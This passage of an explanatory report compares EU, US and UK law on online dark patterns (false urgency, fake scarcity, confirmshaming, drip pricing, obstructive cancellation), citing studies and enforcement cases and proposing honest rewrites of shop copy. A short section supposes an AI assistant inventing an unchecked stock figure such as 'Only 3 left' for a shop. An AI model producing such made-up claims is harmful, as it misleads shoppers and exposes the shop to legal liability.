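The proposal also covers subscriptions. Businesses would have to send reminders before automatic renewal and provide an online function labelled "terminate the contract here". They could not make ending a contract more burdensome than signing up. A free trial could become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agreed.

### Fines and timing

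The maximum fine reported in headlines about the proposal, 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, comes from a companion proposal. That proposal would revise the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, which now governs how national authorities work together, and would for the first time let the Commission itself investigate breaches of consumer law and fine companies.

It could do so only if the infringement harmed consumers, or was likely to, in at least two thirds of member states that together contain at least two thirds of the EU's population. Small and medium-sized companies would be exempt.

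National authorities would handle everything else. According to William Fry, the proposal keeps an existing rule that the maximum national fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the member states concerned. For a shop with €5 million of turnover in those countries, the maximum would have to be at least €200,000. Courts and authorities could also order a trader to disclose evidence about how an interface works and affects consumers. Legal 500's article of 25 November adds that failing to produce it could count against the business. Such evidence might include records of a shop's requests to an AI assistant.

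None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text and can change the proposal. There is no timetable. According to Legal 500's article of 19 November, businesses would have twelve months between the law's entry into force and its application. The current Directive remains in force until then.

### Arguments over the proposal

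In support of its proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission says that more than 80% of popular shopping websites and apps contain manipulative marketing tactics, which cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year (TechCentral.ie, *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*). It estimates that the act could save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year. Michael McGrath, the consumer protection commissioner, argues that people deserve the same protection online as in a physical shop (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026).

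The €13.7 billion annual benefit includes the value of time that consumers would no longer waste. Mediafax reports €88.4 billion in avoided financial losses for 2025 to 2035, or between €8 billion and €9 billion a year. If the two estimates are comparable, more than a third of the annual benefit is saved time. The avoided financial losses alone are still many times the €678 million a year that the Commission expects businesses to pay in recurring costs. All of these estimates cover the whole package and don't measure how much consumers would gain from a ban on any one kind of wording.

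In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asked for a general ban on dark patterns and explicit blacklist entries for the common ones. It also wanted businesses to have to prove they comply when consumers point to possible misconduct.

During the public consultation, companies including Apple, Google and TikTok argued that existing EU law already addresses the harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, written before the proposal appeared, grants that this argument has "surface appeal" because some of the Act's goals are already law. The companies have a good point about false statements. The Directive already prohibits made-up deadlines and stock figures, but a sweep by national authorities, reported in 2023, found manipulative practices at many of the shops they checked,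 which suggests the problem is weak enforcement more than missing rules.

The companies' argument is much weaker for confirmshaming, which the Directive covers only if it counts as undue influence, and that is open to dispute. Adding it to the blacklist would ban it without requiring proof of harm in each case.

*The Digital Fairness Act*, a guide to the proposal by the industry body techUK, calls Article 10's definition "somewhat vague" and notes that the blacklist supplements it. The Commission could add to that list as technology changes, without a new law. That would help authorities keep up with new tricks, but businesses would be less certain that copy they publish today will stay legal.

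Other critics find the proposal too weak. A German commentary, *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls the general ban on dark patterns ambitious but says much will depend on effective enforcement. Its main complaints concern other parts of the Act, such as personalised advertising and pricing. Members of the European Parliament who criticise the proposal in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* focus on addictive design. These critics have objected less to the ban on shaming and false scarcity.

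### Section 5 of the FTC Act

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. There is no federal blacklist of dark patterns.

The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the seller intended to deceive. It presumes that express claims are material, so a shop that states a false deadline would have difficulty arguing that the deadline didn't matter to customers.

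Courts judge an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable consumer takes from it. A federal appeals court said in *Sterling Drug* (1963) that "the entire mosaic should be viewed rather than each tile separately". A technically accurate page can therefore be deceptive. If a large heading advertises trainers for $39, the page may be deceptive even if pale text at the foot mentions a compulsory $6 charge. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), another appeals court applied the same reasoning to cheques that signed people up for a paid service when they cashed them, a condition disclosed in the small print.

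Under the net impression test, a line of copy cannot be judged properly without the rest of the page, which matters for an assistant that writes only part of it. The assistant might write accurate small print for a misleading heading, or an accurate heading that becomes misleading once the shop moves the price terms to another screen.

American advertisers also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. "Almost gone" is a vague but objective claim about stock. A shop that hasn't counted its boots has no reasonable basis for it, even if an assistant suggested the wording. The result is similar under Article 12 of the EU Directive, but the American duty applies as soon as the shop makes the claim.

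A practice that deceives nobody can still be unfair, but only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. Unexpected charges and blocked cancellations can meet this standard, since many small losses add up. A shaming button on a newsletter pop-up almost certainly doesn't, because the reader can decline the offer by pressing it.

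### ROSCA's three requirements

Subscriptions sold online are also subject to the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, known as ROSCA. It covers negative options, offers in which the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to be charged. The shop's free-delivery club is one, because members pay every month until they do something to stop it. A seller of such a club to American consumers must:

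1. disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining the customer's billing information;
2. obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging them;
3. provide simple mechanisms for stopping recurring charges.

Under these requirements, the monthly price and the fact that the subscription renews must appear before the card form on the sign-up page. The button must make clear that the customer is agreeing to pay, which "Get free delivery" alone does not do. A cancellation page that tells customers to phone on a weekday morning is hard to describe as a simple mechanism when they joined with two clicks.

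ROSCA doesn't define "simple", and sellers have argued about how many screens and retention offers it allows. The FTC tried to set more detailed standards in its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025. ROSCA still applies, and courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. A first breach of Section 5 alone usually carries no civil penalty.

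### The UK's 2024 Act

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had implemented the EU Directive. Its rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025 and keep much of the earlier structure, including the ban on false claims that an offer will last only a very limited time. They are stricter about drip pricing. An advertisement that invites people to buy must give the total price, including every compulsory charge, and leaving one out is unlawful whether or not it would change anyone's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. The Act also requires sellers to give subscribers a straightforward way to cancel, but the government scheduled the subscription rules to start later than the rest.

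### The five patterns compared

These regimes differ most on confirmshaming. The shop's "I'd rather pay full price" button is probably lawful on its own in the United States, since it neither misleads nor causes substantial injury. In the EU and the UK, a regulator would have to argue that it amounts to undue influence or falls short of professional diligence. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban it in all circumstances, and Legal 500's article of 19 November gives a nearly identical line, "No thanks, I'd rather pay more", as an example.

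The regimes agree much more closely on false statements. In the table, "banned" includes practices that are unlawful once a regulator shows they are likely to affect consumers' decisions. "Arguable" means the result depends on a contested legal test or on the details. The table leaves out the Digital Services Act because an exclusion in the Act covers most copy of this kind.

| Pattern | EU Directive, now in force | Proposed Digital Fairness Act | US: Section 5 and ROSCA | UK 2024 Act |
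|---|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | Banned; false claims of a very limited time are blacklisted | Banned; the blacklist entry carries over | Banned as deception | Banned; false claims of a very limited time are blacklisted |
| Fake scarcity | Banned if false; arguable if nobody checked | Banned; the blacklist covers false or ambiguous claims | Banned if false or without a reasonable basis | Banned if false; arguable if nobody checked |
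| Confirmshaming | Arguable | Banned | Lawful on its own in most cases | Arguable |
| Drip pricing | Banned if the omission is likely to change a decision | Banned | Banned for live-event tickets and short-term lodging under a 2025 FTC rule; arguable elsewhere | Banned |
| Obstructive cancellation | Arguable; banned if the barriers amount to an aggressive practice | Banned | Banned for online negative options, with disputes over what counts as "simple" | Arguable; banned once the subscription rules apply |

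## False urgency and fake scarcity

"Ends tonight", "Only 3 left" and "12 people are viewing this" are factual claims that the shop publishing them can check. EU, UK and US law prohibit such claims when they are false and likely to affect a purchase. A copywriter can rarely tell from the wording alone that a claim is false, so they need to know what would make each line true.

"Ends tonight" tells shoppers that the deal won't be available tomorrow. A shopper who reads it in the evening is deciding whether to buy now or wait until morning, and tomorrow's price determines whether waiting will cost them money. The claim is false if the same deal or a similar one is available the next morning, even if the seller takes the banner down at midnight.

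"Only 3 left" should be based on a recent count of the product in the size and colour the reader has chosen. Most readers will also infer that the shop can't easily get more. If forty more are arriving on Thursday, the number is accurate but the reader may hurry for no reason, so the copy ought to mention the delivery.

"12 people are viewing this" is true only if twelve people have that product's page open at that moment. Some shops in the survey by Mathur and colleagues stated a time period instead. TK Maxx counted the people who had put a product in their cart in the last 72 hours, and J.C. Penney counted views over 24 hours. A stated period makes the claim easier to check.

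"In high demand!" implies a comparison even without a number. Wowcher, a British deals site, agreed with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2024 on standards for such claims. According to Lewis Silkin's *CMA issues update in Wowcher dark patterns investigation* (2024), a claim of high demand must match both the deal's sales figures and its popularity relative to similar deals, so a boot that sells no faster than the shop's other boots would not qualify.

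### True, false, engineered and unchecked

Claims about time and stock fall into four kinds. The table shows how the same words can belong to any of them, depending on the facts.

| Kind of claim | "Ends tonight" | "Only 3 left" |
|---|---|---|
| True | The sale closes at midnight and normal prices return in the morning | The stock system shows three pairs in the reader's size |
| False | The sale runs until June | The stockroom holds sixty pairs |
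| True but engineered | The sale closes on Sunday night and an equivalent one opens on Monday | The shop lists three pairs at a time and adds more as they sell |
| Unchecked | The writer doesn't know when the sale closes | The writer put a 3 into a template |

An engineered claim is hard to fault word by word. The Sunday sale does end on Sunday, but readers take the deadline to mean they will pay more if they wait, and on Monday the price is no higher. EU law can already treat accurate copy like this as misleading, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would also ban circumvention. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as a ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. A shop that renamed its permanent sale every Monday might breach that ban as well.

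Shops can hold more than one honest sale a year. If a spring sale ends in April and the next sale is in July, the April deadline is real, because a shopper who misses it has to wait three months. The deadline would be a pretence if the next sale started a day later. For gaps in between, a useful test is whether a shopper who knew the shop's sale calendar would still see any reason to hurry.

Another line that is hard to judge is "only two seats left at this price", which the Cyprus Mail gives as an example of what the EU wants to stop. An airline decides how many seats to sell at each price, so it creates this scarcity itself. The line is still honest and useful if the third passenger has to pay more. It is engineered if the airline releases two more seats at the old price as soon as the first two sell. It can also mislead people into thinking the plane is nearly full when only the cheap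 seats are running out.

Unchecked claims are a particular risk when an assistant writes the copy. An assistant given a product description and asked for urgency may write "Only 3 left" because 3 is a plausible number. Even if the figure is right, it implies a count that nobody made. "Selling fast" doesn't imply a count, but the shop still needs evidence for it.

Even a number that someone has checked soon goes out of date. If the shop has three pairs on Monday morning and the assistant writes "Only 3 left" in a banner, the banner is wrong after the next order. A stock figure belongs in copy only where the shop's stock system will supply and update it. The assistant can write "Only [number] left in size [size]" and leave the placeholders visible.

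### Testing timers and counts

To test for false claims, Mathur and colleagues had their crawler revisit the relevant sites every four hours for five days. They joined the screenshots of each countdown timer into a video and watched what happened when the timer reached zero. They called a timer deceptive if the same offer remained valid after it ran out, whether or not the timer restarted.

Of the 393 countdown timers, 157 (40%) were deceptive. The deceptive timers appeared on 140 sites. On the fashion site JustFab, for example, an offer was still available after its 60-minute countdown expired.

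The researchers excluded sites whose stock numbers stayed the same between visits, then worked out how the other sites generated theirs. They identified 17 of the 632 stock messages as deceptive. Sixteen of the 17 sites reduced the count on a fixed schedule, regardless of what customers bought, and the other generated a random number each time the page loaded. Eight of the 17 used ready-made software, such as Hurrify and Booster, two popular add-ons for Shopify stores.

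The researchers checked messages about other shoppers by searching the pages' source code for invented names, places and numbers. They identified 29 of the 313 messages as deceptive, across 20 sites. Most of these sites generated the messages at random, for instance by using a random number for how many people were "currently viewing" a product. ThredUp, which sells second-hand clothes, combined made-up names and locations with a fixed list of products that it always described as "just sold".

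Mathur and colleagues could watch a timer reach zero, but their stock test missed the simplest fake, a number typed into the page that never changes. Their results therefore don't show that shops lie about time far more often than about stock. An assistant that writes "Only 3 left" as plain text produces that kind of fake. The researchers also ignored messages about other shoppers that came from the shop's own server, because they couldn't see how the server generated them. Because of these two gaps, the figures of 17 and 29 are minimums.

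The timer figure could also be too low. A timer with more than five days left would not have reached zero during the test, and a sale that closed and reopened a week later would have looked genuine.

Some messages look suspicious even without a test. Of 47 high-demand messages, 38 appeared regardless of which product was on the page or what was in the cart. The shoe retailer 6pm put "Only X left" on nearly all its products and showed "You just missed it" for every sold-out product, including some that had been out of stock for days. The limited-time messages gave no deadline, even in the small print, so readers had no way to check them.

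### What one message does to a sale

Mathur and colleagues connect these messages with two cognitive biases. Scarcity bias, the tendency to value things more when they are scarce, helps explain why timers and stock counts might work. A count of viewers might persuade through the bandwagon effect, the tendency to value something more because others seem to value it.

The experiments that isolated a single message differ on how strong these effects are. Such messages swayed shoppers in Koh and Seah's study, but not the people to whom Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a data protection plan.

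A simulated shop has no real stock to run out of, and participants usually can't check a deadline. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to a message they may believe, and a true message in the same words should work about as well as a false one. Inventing messages helps a shop only when it has no real deadline or shortage to report. That gain is uncertain, and the false messages create a legal risk and give customers a reason to distrust the shop's real deadlines later.

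In a more useful experiment, a shop would show an accurate stock count to half its visitors and none to the others, then compare returns as well as sales. If the count only hurried people into buying boots they later sent back, a higher conversion rate would overstate its value.

### The mattress sellers and the deals site

UK regulators have acted against Wowcher and two mattress companies, Simba Sleep and Emma Sleep, over this kind of copy. Wowcher's homepage had a permanent clock counting down to midnight, which suggested that the deals might end then. Even an accurate countdown can mislead shoppers if the same deals are still available after it ends.

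In November 2023 the CMA warned that Wowcher's claims could suggest that prices would rise or products would become unavailable, which was often untrue. In July 2024 the company signed undertakings, or formal promises to the regulator. DLA Piper's *CMA secures undertakings from Wowcher in dark patterns investigation* reports that Wowcher agreed to remove the midnight clock. According to the CMA's *Wowcher Group* case page, the company must also make all its timers, scarcity claims and popularity claims clear and accurate. Wowcher's refunds to more than 870,000 customers were for a membership with a pre-ticked box, so they don't show what a false timer costs a business.

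Taylor Wessing's *CMA secures undertakings from Wowcher and Simba Sleep* (2024) describes similar promises by Simba Sleep about its discounts and countdown clocks. Emma Sleep's case went to court, and the High Court approved a settlement on 22 May 2026. The CMA (2026) announced that the company had admitted breaking consumer law with misleading timers, false "high demand" messages and misleading discount claims. Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) notes that directors could be imprisoned if the company breaches the court's order.

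Emma Sleep presented its headline discounts as limited-time offers but ran them without a break from January to October 2022 and again from December 2022 to March 2024, according to Bristows' *Wake‑up call for Emma Sleep*. Gowling WLG's *Misleading sales practices* reports that the company's countdown timers restarted when a shopper refreshed the page or when the time ran out.

Under the settlement, Emma Sleep can't advertise a "limited time" deal if substantially similar deals continue after the deadline. This is a good test for any sale with a deadline because it depends on what deals shoppers can still get afterward, whatever the promotion is called. However, it doesn't specify how long a shop must wait between sales.

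A court might reject a rule that every shop must wait a fixed time, say thirty days, between sales. In July 2026 the High Court rejected a separate CMA request for a fixed ratio between full-price and discounted sales in a case about Emma Sleep's "was/now" prices, which compare a discounted price with an earlier one. Slaughter and May's *High Court’s Emma Sleep judgment offers insights into misleading reference prices* (2026) reports that the court called the ratio unworkable and unjustified, partly because it left out factors that affect how an average consumer sees the price. The same objection could apply to a fixed wait between sales.

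Lewis Silkin reads the settlement as a benchmark for lines such as "High demand!" and "50+ sold today", which it thinks are likely to mislead if stock is not at risk of running out. That seems right for "High demand!" beside a countdown clock but too strict for an accurate sales figure on its own, since a reader can learn that a mattress is popular without concluding that it will soon sell out.

The Emma Sleep case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The CMA opened its investigation in November 2022, but the continuous discounts ran until March 2024. The court order came more than two years after that. The CMA's newer power to fine companies directly may shorten later cases.

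### Harder examples

A last-day reminder email such as "The spring sale ends at midnight" helps people who meant to buy something and forgot. It is honest if the shop intends to end the sale then, even if the website crashes that evening and the shop adds a day. A shop that extends every sale knows the deadline is false when it sends the email.

Mathur and colleagues included shipping deadlines among their urgency messages, but "Order within 2 hours for delivery tomorrow" is useful information if the courier really collects then.

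**A stock count for one warehouse.** Suppose the shoe shop has three pairs of boots in Dublin and sixty in Lyon. "Only 3 left" is false for a customer in Dublin if the shop can send a pair from Lyon at the same price and speed. If boots from Lyon take a week longer, "3 left for delivery by Friday" is accurate and tells the customer that only the faster delivery is limited.

"While stocks last" normally means that a shop has a limited quantity at the offer price and doesn't promise to order more. It doesn't imply that stock is already low, so a shop with two thousand pairs of shoes can use it. The phrase becomes misleading if the shop keeps reordering the same shoes at the same price. If the shop emails the offer to fifty thousand people and has only four pairs, the phrase is too weak, and the email should give the number.

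Some discount timers do expire, but restart for each new visitor. A pop-up gives a visitor 10% off for fifteen minutes, after which the code stops working. The deadline is real for each person, even though the shop chose it only to make them decide faster.

Whether this timer misleads depends mainly on what the visitor can get after it expires. If the same person can join the newsletter tomorrow and receive another 10% code, the timer fails the test in the Emma Sleep settlement. If each customer gets the discount only once, the claim is honest, and the remaining objection is to the pressure. Fifteen minutes may be enough to choose socks, but it is very little time to choose a mattress. "Your 10% code works until Friday" would still give people a reason to return.

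The same reasoning applies to messages like "Your cart will expire in 10:00 minutes", which the crawl also recorded. A theatre that holds seats during checkout has to release them eventually, and buyers need to know when. A shoe shop should use the message only if it reserves the pair and makes it available to other people when the time runs out.

### Repeating a true warning

Even a true stock warning can become unfair if it is repeated. For example, a shop with only two pairs left might show "Still only 2 left!" on the cart, address and payment pages. The leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act listed repeated stock warnings separately from false claims about availability, so that entry presumably covered true warnings too. *"Palikusi tikai viena prece!" Eiropas Savienība gatavojas aizliegt interneta veikalu viltības*, from the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, describes repeated stock warnings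 as intrusive and says they encourage people to decide in a hurry.

The argument for such a ban is that the first warning already gives readers the relevant fact. The second and third add only pressure, and they appear while readers are checking the total and the delivery charge and perhaps reconsidering the purchase. A warning on every product has a similar effect, because readers can't tell which items are unusually scarce.

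One argument for low-stock messages is that readers want the information. Spider's Web's *Zostały już tylko dwie sztuki?* (2026), a Polish article on the draft, points out that these messages can be true and that sellers could still tell customers when stock is limited. A shopper who spends ten minutes looking for a bank card and then finds that the boots have sold out may wish the shop had been more insistent.

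That reply justifies one clear notice before checkout and another if the number changes, but not the same sentence on three screens. A shop worried about disappointing people at the last step could reserve the pair while they pay, and then it wouldn't need to repeat the warning.

### Rewriting three lines

If the shoe shop confirms that its sale ends on Sunday, that its website can show live stock, and that it keeps sales records, an assistant could replace each of the following lines with a true one.

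> "Hurry! Ends tonight!"
>
> "The spring sale ends on Sunday at midnight."

The new line keeps the real reason to decide soon and lets readers plan. "Hurry" adds nothing once they know the date. If the shop hadn't yet chosen a closing date, it could truthfully say no more about timing than "The spring sale is on now."

> "Almost gone! Only 3 left!"
>
> "[Number] pairs left in size [size]."

This version keeps the warning for people who would be sorry to miss the boots. The website should fill in the blanks and show the line only when stock in the chosen size is low, so a shopper whose size has sixty pairs left doesn't see it. If more pairs are on the way, the shop can add their delivery date.

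> "12 people are viewing this boot right now!"
>
> "40 pairs sold in the past month."

The sales figure, if the records support it, still reassures readers that other people buy the boot, which helps those who can't try it on. The copy no longer suggests that twelve other shoppers are competing to buy it. A new boot has no sales history, so its copy would need to describe the boot itself, with a line such as "Waterproof leather, with soles a cobbler can replace," which the shop would also have to check.

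## Confirmshaming and confusing choices

A button that says "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price" makes no claim about the shop, so checking a stock count or sales calendar can't settle whether the wording is acceptable. Confusing labels, such as a double negative beside a tick box, don't need to state anything false either, but they depend on readers misunderstanding them, whereas shaming only affects readers who understand the button.

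### The parts of a shaming refusal

Confirmshaming words the option to refuse as a statement by the reader that makes them feel bad about themselves. The shoe shop's pop-up adds "I'd rather pay full price" to "No thanks", which makes readers who decline feel silly about money.

Copy is confirmshaming only if it has all of these parts. "Only fools pay full price" at the top of the pop-up would be a rude slogan, but readers could leave without calling themselves fools. "No thanks, my inbox is full" is written in the reader's voice, but it gives a sensible reason for refusing, so readers can press the button without insulting themselves.

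*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a checklist for verifying that a test page contains confirmshaming. The page must offer a clear choice between accepting and declining. The decline option must use legible, guilt-inducing language, and the accept option must be neutral or positive. One sample refusal is "No thanks, I prefer to stay uninformed."

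The name "confirmshaming" is slightly odd, since the practice shames people who decline. "Declineshaming" is suggested as a more logical name on CustomerThink, a site about customer service and marketing, which also mentions "manipulinks", a term from the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group. Mathur and colleagues found the practice most often in pop-ups that offered a discount in exchange for an email address.

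### The argument that it is manipulative

Confirmshaming is the hardest of the five patterns to condemn. It usually doesn't mislead users about the price or the product, and they can still refuse with one click. Mathur and colleagues classify it as asymmetric, because it burdens only one of the options, but not as covert, because users can see the attempt to influence them. Any complaint has to be about the influence itself, which is also why the pattern's legal status in the EU is open to argument.

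The case against the shop's button has five premises:

1. Declining a newsletter is a reasonable choice and nothing to be ashamed of.
2. The button presents declining as foolish, and readers must press it to decline.
3. The added words tell readers nothing useful about the newsletter, so they can change a decision only by making refusal uncomfortable.
4. It is manipulation to steer people's choices with an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or with a penalty for refusing.
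5. A shop shouldn't manipulate its readers when a plain label would let them refuse just as easily.

If these are all true, the shop shouldn't use the button.

People have no good reason to feel uneasy about declining a newsletter, but they may have one if they decline a free repair for a faulty car brake. Even then, the copy should state the danger instead of insulting the driver, because an insult gives no information about the brake.

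The second premise is weaker if the pop-up has a visible "×" that closes it. A contributor to the design magazine UX Booth recalls easily closing a shaming pop-up this way on a favourite recipe site. People who don't notice the "×", or who think they must answer, still face the insult.

Some companies have been open about the mechanism in the third premise. Thrive Themes' *Will Shaming Your Visitors for Closing a Lightbox Increase Opt-ins?* describes a test of sign-up forms on the software company's own website. The hypothesis was that more people would sign up if the company made them uncomfortable about clicking the "no thanks" link. Other companies may only want to sound friendly, or may have copied the line from a template. The premise applies to them too, because it is about how the words work.

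The fourth premise depends on the trickery and pressure accounts of manipulation, so someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would reject it.

### Sign-ups and trust

The technology site Built In reports confirmshaming figures from a study led by Lior Strahilevitz, apparently the second of the data protection experiments. Of 612 people who saw a refusal option worded to shame them, 120 (19.6%) accepted a dubious programme, compared with 191 of 1,289 (14.8%) in the control group. The difference of 4.8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 to 8.5 points.

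About a quarter of the people who accepted in the shaming group would therefore have refused if asked plainly. But for each extra person who accepted, about 17 read the insult and refused anyway, which a shop won't notice if it looks only at its conversion rate.

In *SusBench*, which mainly tests AI agents, confirmshaming was significantly less effective than trick wording, preselection or hidden information. It was about as effective as fake social proof, which is invented evidence of what other people do.

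The effect of shaming on trust in a brand is less clear. Built In reports that confirmshaming had no significant effect on people's mood in Strahilevitz's study. That is some evidence that it doesn't make customers angry, but people in a good mood can still think less of a company.

Designers tend to expect confirmshaming to hurt the businesses that use it. *Confirmshaming*, by the digital agency iO, quotes Kate Moran and Kim Flaherty of Nielsen Norman Group, who predict that the disrespect will probably cost businesses more in the long run than the extra sign-ups bring in. iO adds that people who don't want a newsletter will throw it away unread. Both predictions are plausible, but they are professional opinions. iO also claims that confirmshaming often has the opposite of its intended effect, which doesn't fit Strahilevitz's figures.

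Voigt and colleagues studied trust directly in a 2021 paper, *Dark patterns in online shopping*. (The study of impulse buying with the same title is a different paper.) They built a clean and a dark version of an online shop. The dark one had a confirmshaming pop-up, but it also slipped a €1 vinyl record into the basket and put a double negative beside the newsletter tick box. Any loss of trust in the dark shop could therefore be due to the record rather than the pop-up.

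The pop-up was also an unusual example of shaming. Its message was to "Be cool" and follow a link to an Instagram page. This wording flatters people who accept and perhaps implies that refusing is uncool, but nobody has to say so in order to refuse.

A shop could get a better answer by showing half its visitors a plain refusal option and the rest a shaming one, then comparing how many in each group open the newsletter, unsubscribe or buy again over the next six months.

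### Objections and replies

Most readers recognize confirmshaming as manipulation, since four in five people in Strahilevitz's shaming group refused. UX Booth suggests that people become desensitized to such lines, much as they stop noticing banner advertisements. But people can recognize a guilt trip and still give in to it, and some evidently did. The people who gave in may not be a random selection, given that mild dark patterns worked better on less educated people in the first data protection experiment.

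Defenders can also point out that friends and charities use guilt, but in those cases there is a reason for the feeling. A friend who says "You promised to help me move" is right to make someone feel guilty if they did promise. A charity that describes a famine may cause guilt by telling people about something that matters. A shoe shop has no such reason to make people feel guilty for withholding their email address, because they don't owe it one.

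This reply doesn't excuse a charity that labels the decline button on its donation page "No, let them go hungry". That is confirmshaming, and arguably worse than the shop's button because the accusation is more serious. The person declining may have given to another charity that morning or have no money to spare. The charity can describe the famine as vividly as the facts allow and still label the button "Not today".

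The objection that the effect is small is stronger. An increase of 4.8 points is much less than hidden terms or trick questions can produce, and a regulator with a limited budget should probably pursue those first. The size of the effect also matters to the legal test of material distortion. But a small effect doesn't refute the argument, which is about how the button influences people rather than how many it influences, and the button would insult visitors even if it influenced none of them.

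### From "No thanks" to "I don't like good deals"

The table ranks possible refusals from most to least acceptable. All but the last could appear on the shoe shop's pop-up. The line about an "incredible offer" comes from the University of Chicago's *The dirty tricks of online shopping, designed to make you spend more*, and the one about YouTube tutorials comes from Thrive Themes' test. "I don't like good deals" is Lewis Silkin's example of a button for leaving a mailing list.

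| Refusal | What it says or implies | Judgment | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No thanks" | The reader declines | Acceptable | Already neutral |
| "Continue without 10% off" | What the reader gives up | Acceptable if true | Already neutral |
| "No thanks, my inbox is full" | The reader has a sensible reason | Acceptable | "No thanks" |
| "No thanks, I'll pay full price" | What declining will cost | Borderline | "Continue at full price" |
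| "No thanks, I don't want to take advantage of this incredible offer" | The reader is passing up something wonderful | Mild shaming | "No thanks" |
| "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price" | The reader likes paying more | Shaming | "Continue without 10% off" |
| "No thanks. I'd rather waste my time sifting through outdated YouTube tutorials." | The reader wastes time | Shaming | "No thanks" |
| "I don't like good deals" | The reader has no sense about money | Shaming | "Unsubscribe" |

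The wording of a decline option can state what happens if the reader declines, but it shouldn't imply what kind of person would decline. "I'll pay full price" is just acceptable because it states a consequence, assuming the newsletter is the only way to get the discount. "I'd rather pay full price" goes too far because it attributes to the reader a preference that hardly anyone has. The reader has turned down the emails, and would presumably be happy to have the discount without them.

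Some people would consider the label "I'll pay full price" unacceptable, and they have a point. It's inaccurate for the many visitors who won't buy anything, and the first person makes it sound slightly sulky. "Continue at full price" conveys the same fact without either problem.

A statement can be confirmshaming even if it is literally true. The University of Chicago's example is nearly accurate, since people who refuse an offer don't want to take advantage of it. It is still shaming because the word "incredible" makes an ordinary refusal seem perverse.

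The subject of a confirmshaming line can also make it worse. If the shoe shop sold children's shoes, "No thanks, I don't care about my child's feet" would have the same structure as its present button, but admitting to being a careless parent is far more painful than admitting to being careless with money.

UX Booth notes that brands sometimes write confirmshaming lines because they want to sound conversational. A shop that wants to be funny can joke at its own expense instead of shaming the customer, as in "my inbox is full".

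An offer can still be persuasive when the option to refuse is worded neutrally. In *The Race for Data*, D'Assergio et al. (2024) analysed 1,506 emails in which firms asked people for permission to keep contacting them, and also ran a field experiment. Information alone did not improve the opt-in rate, but combining it with persuasion did better. The study wasn't about shaming, but it suggests that the shop should put its effort into the offer. "Get 10% off your first pair, and hear about new boots before they sell out" gives people reasons to say yes, if subscribers really do hear first.

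### "We're sad to see you go"

The two law firms that treat this sentence as shaming under the proposed Digital Fairness Act are Lewis Silkin and William Fry. Both put it in brackets after a general description, without citing an entry in the blacklist.

Other descriptions of the ban fit the sentence less well. According to Mediafax's account of the leaked draft, the entry covers presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the ban in almost the same words as Lewis Silkin, as covering practices that shame consumers for not making choices that benefit the business, but doesn't include the example. Because the example comes from Lewis Silkin's summary and not the text of the ban, it would be premature to treat the sentence as forbidden.

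It also lacks most elements of confirmshaming. The company describes its own feelings, so the reader doesn't have to say anything, and being missed isn't humiliating. It may cause a little guilt, but hardly more than a shopkeeper's "Sorry you're leaving".

The sentence might change the customer's decision if it appears before they cancel, but not if it appears on a page confirming that the cancellation is complete. A cautious shop can instead write "You've cancelled your membership. Free delivery continues until 30 June," which is also more useful.

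### Double negatives and misleading labels

"Untick this box if you do not want to stop receiving offers" is confusing but doesn't insult anybody. People who want the offers need to untick the box, and people who don't need to leave it ticked. A hurried reader who wants no more emails will probably notice "untick", "do not want" and "offers", untick the box, and keep getting them.

Mathur and colleagues say such trick questions subtly invert the process of opting out. This wording is easier to condemn than shaming because someone who misreads a double negative gets the opposite of what they intended, while a reader who gives in to a shaming button has at least chosen to accept.

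Nearby choices can make the confusion worse. In the dark shop that Voigt and colleagues built, the double negative appeared at checkout, where customers also had to consent to the terms and the privacy policy. People who have just ticked two compulsory boxes may well assume a third is compulsory too.

Even short button labels can cause similar mistakes if they are ambiguous. Suppose a window asks "Cancel your membership?" and offers two buttons, "Cancel" and "Continue". "Cancel" could mean ending the membership or closing the window, and "Continue" could mean going on with the cancellation or with the membership. Designers can easily do this by accident, because "Cancel" is a standard label for closing a window, but the confusion is just as bad for the member as if it were deliberate.

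| Original copy | How readers may misunderstand it | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| "Untick this box if you do not want to stop receiving offers." | Unticking seems to stop the emails | "Email me offers" (with the box empty) |
| "Cancel your membership?" with "Cancel" and "Continue" | Either button could end the membership | "End membership" and "Keep membership" |
| "Continue" on a button that also signs the reader up for the newsletter | It seems only to open the next page | "Join the newsletter" and "Continue without joining" |
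| "Not now" as the only way to refuse | It seems to settle the matter, but the pop-up returns tomorrow | "No thanks" (and the shop stops asking) |
| "No, I don't want to miss these deals" on the refusal button | It sounds like a way of accepting | "No thanks" |

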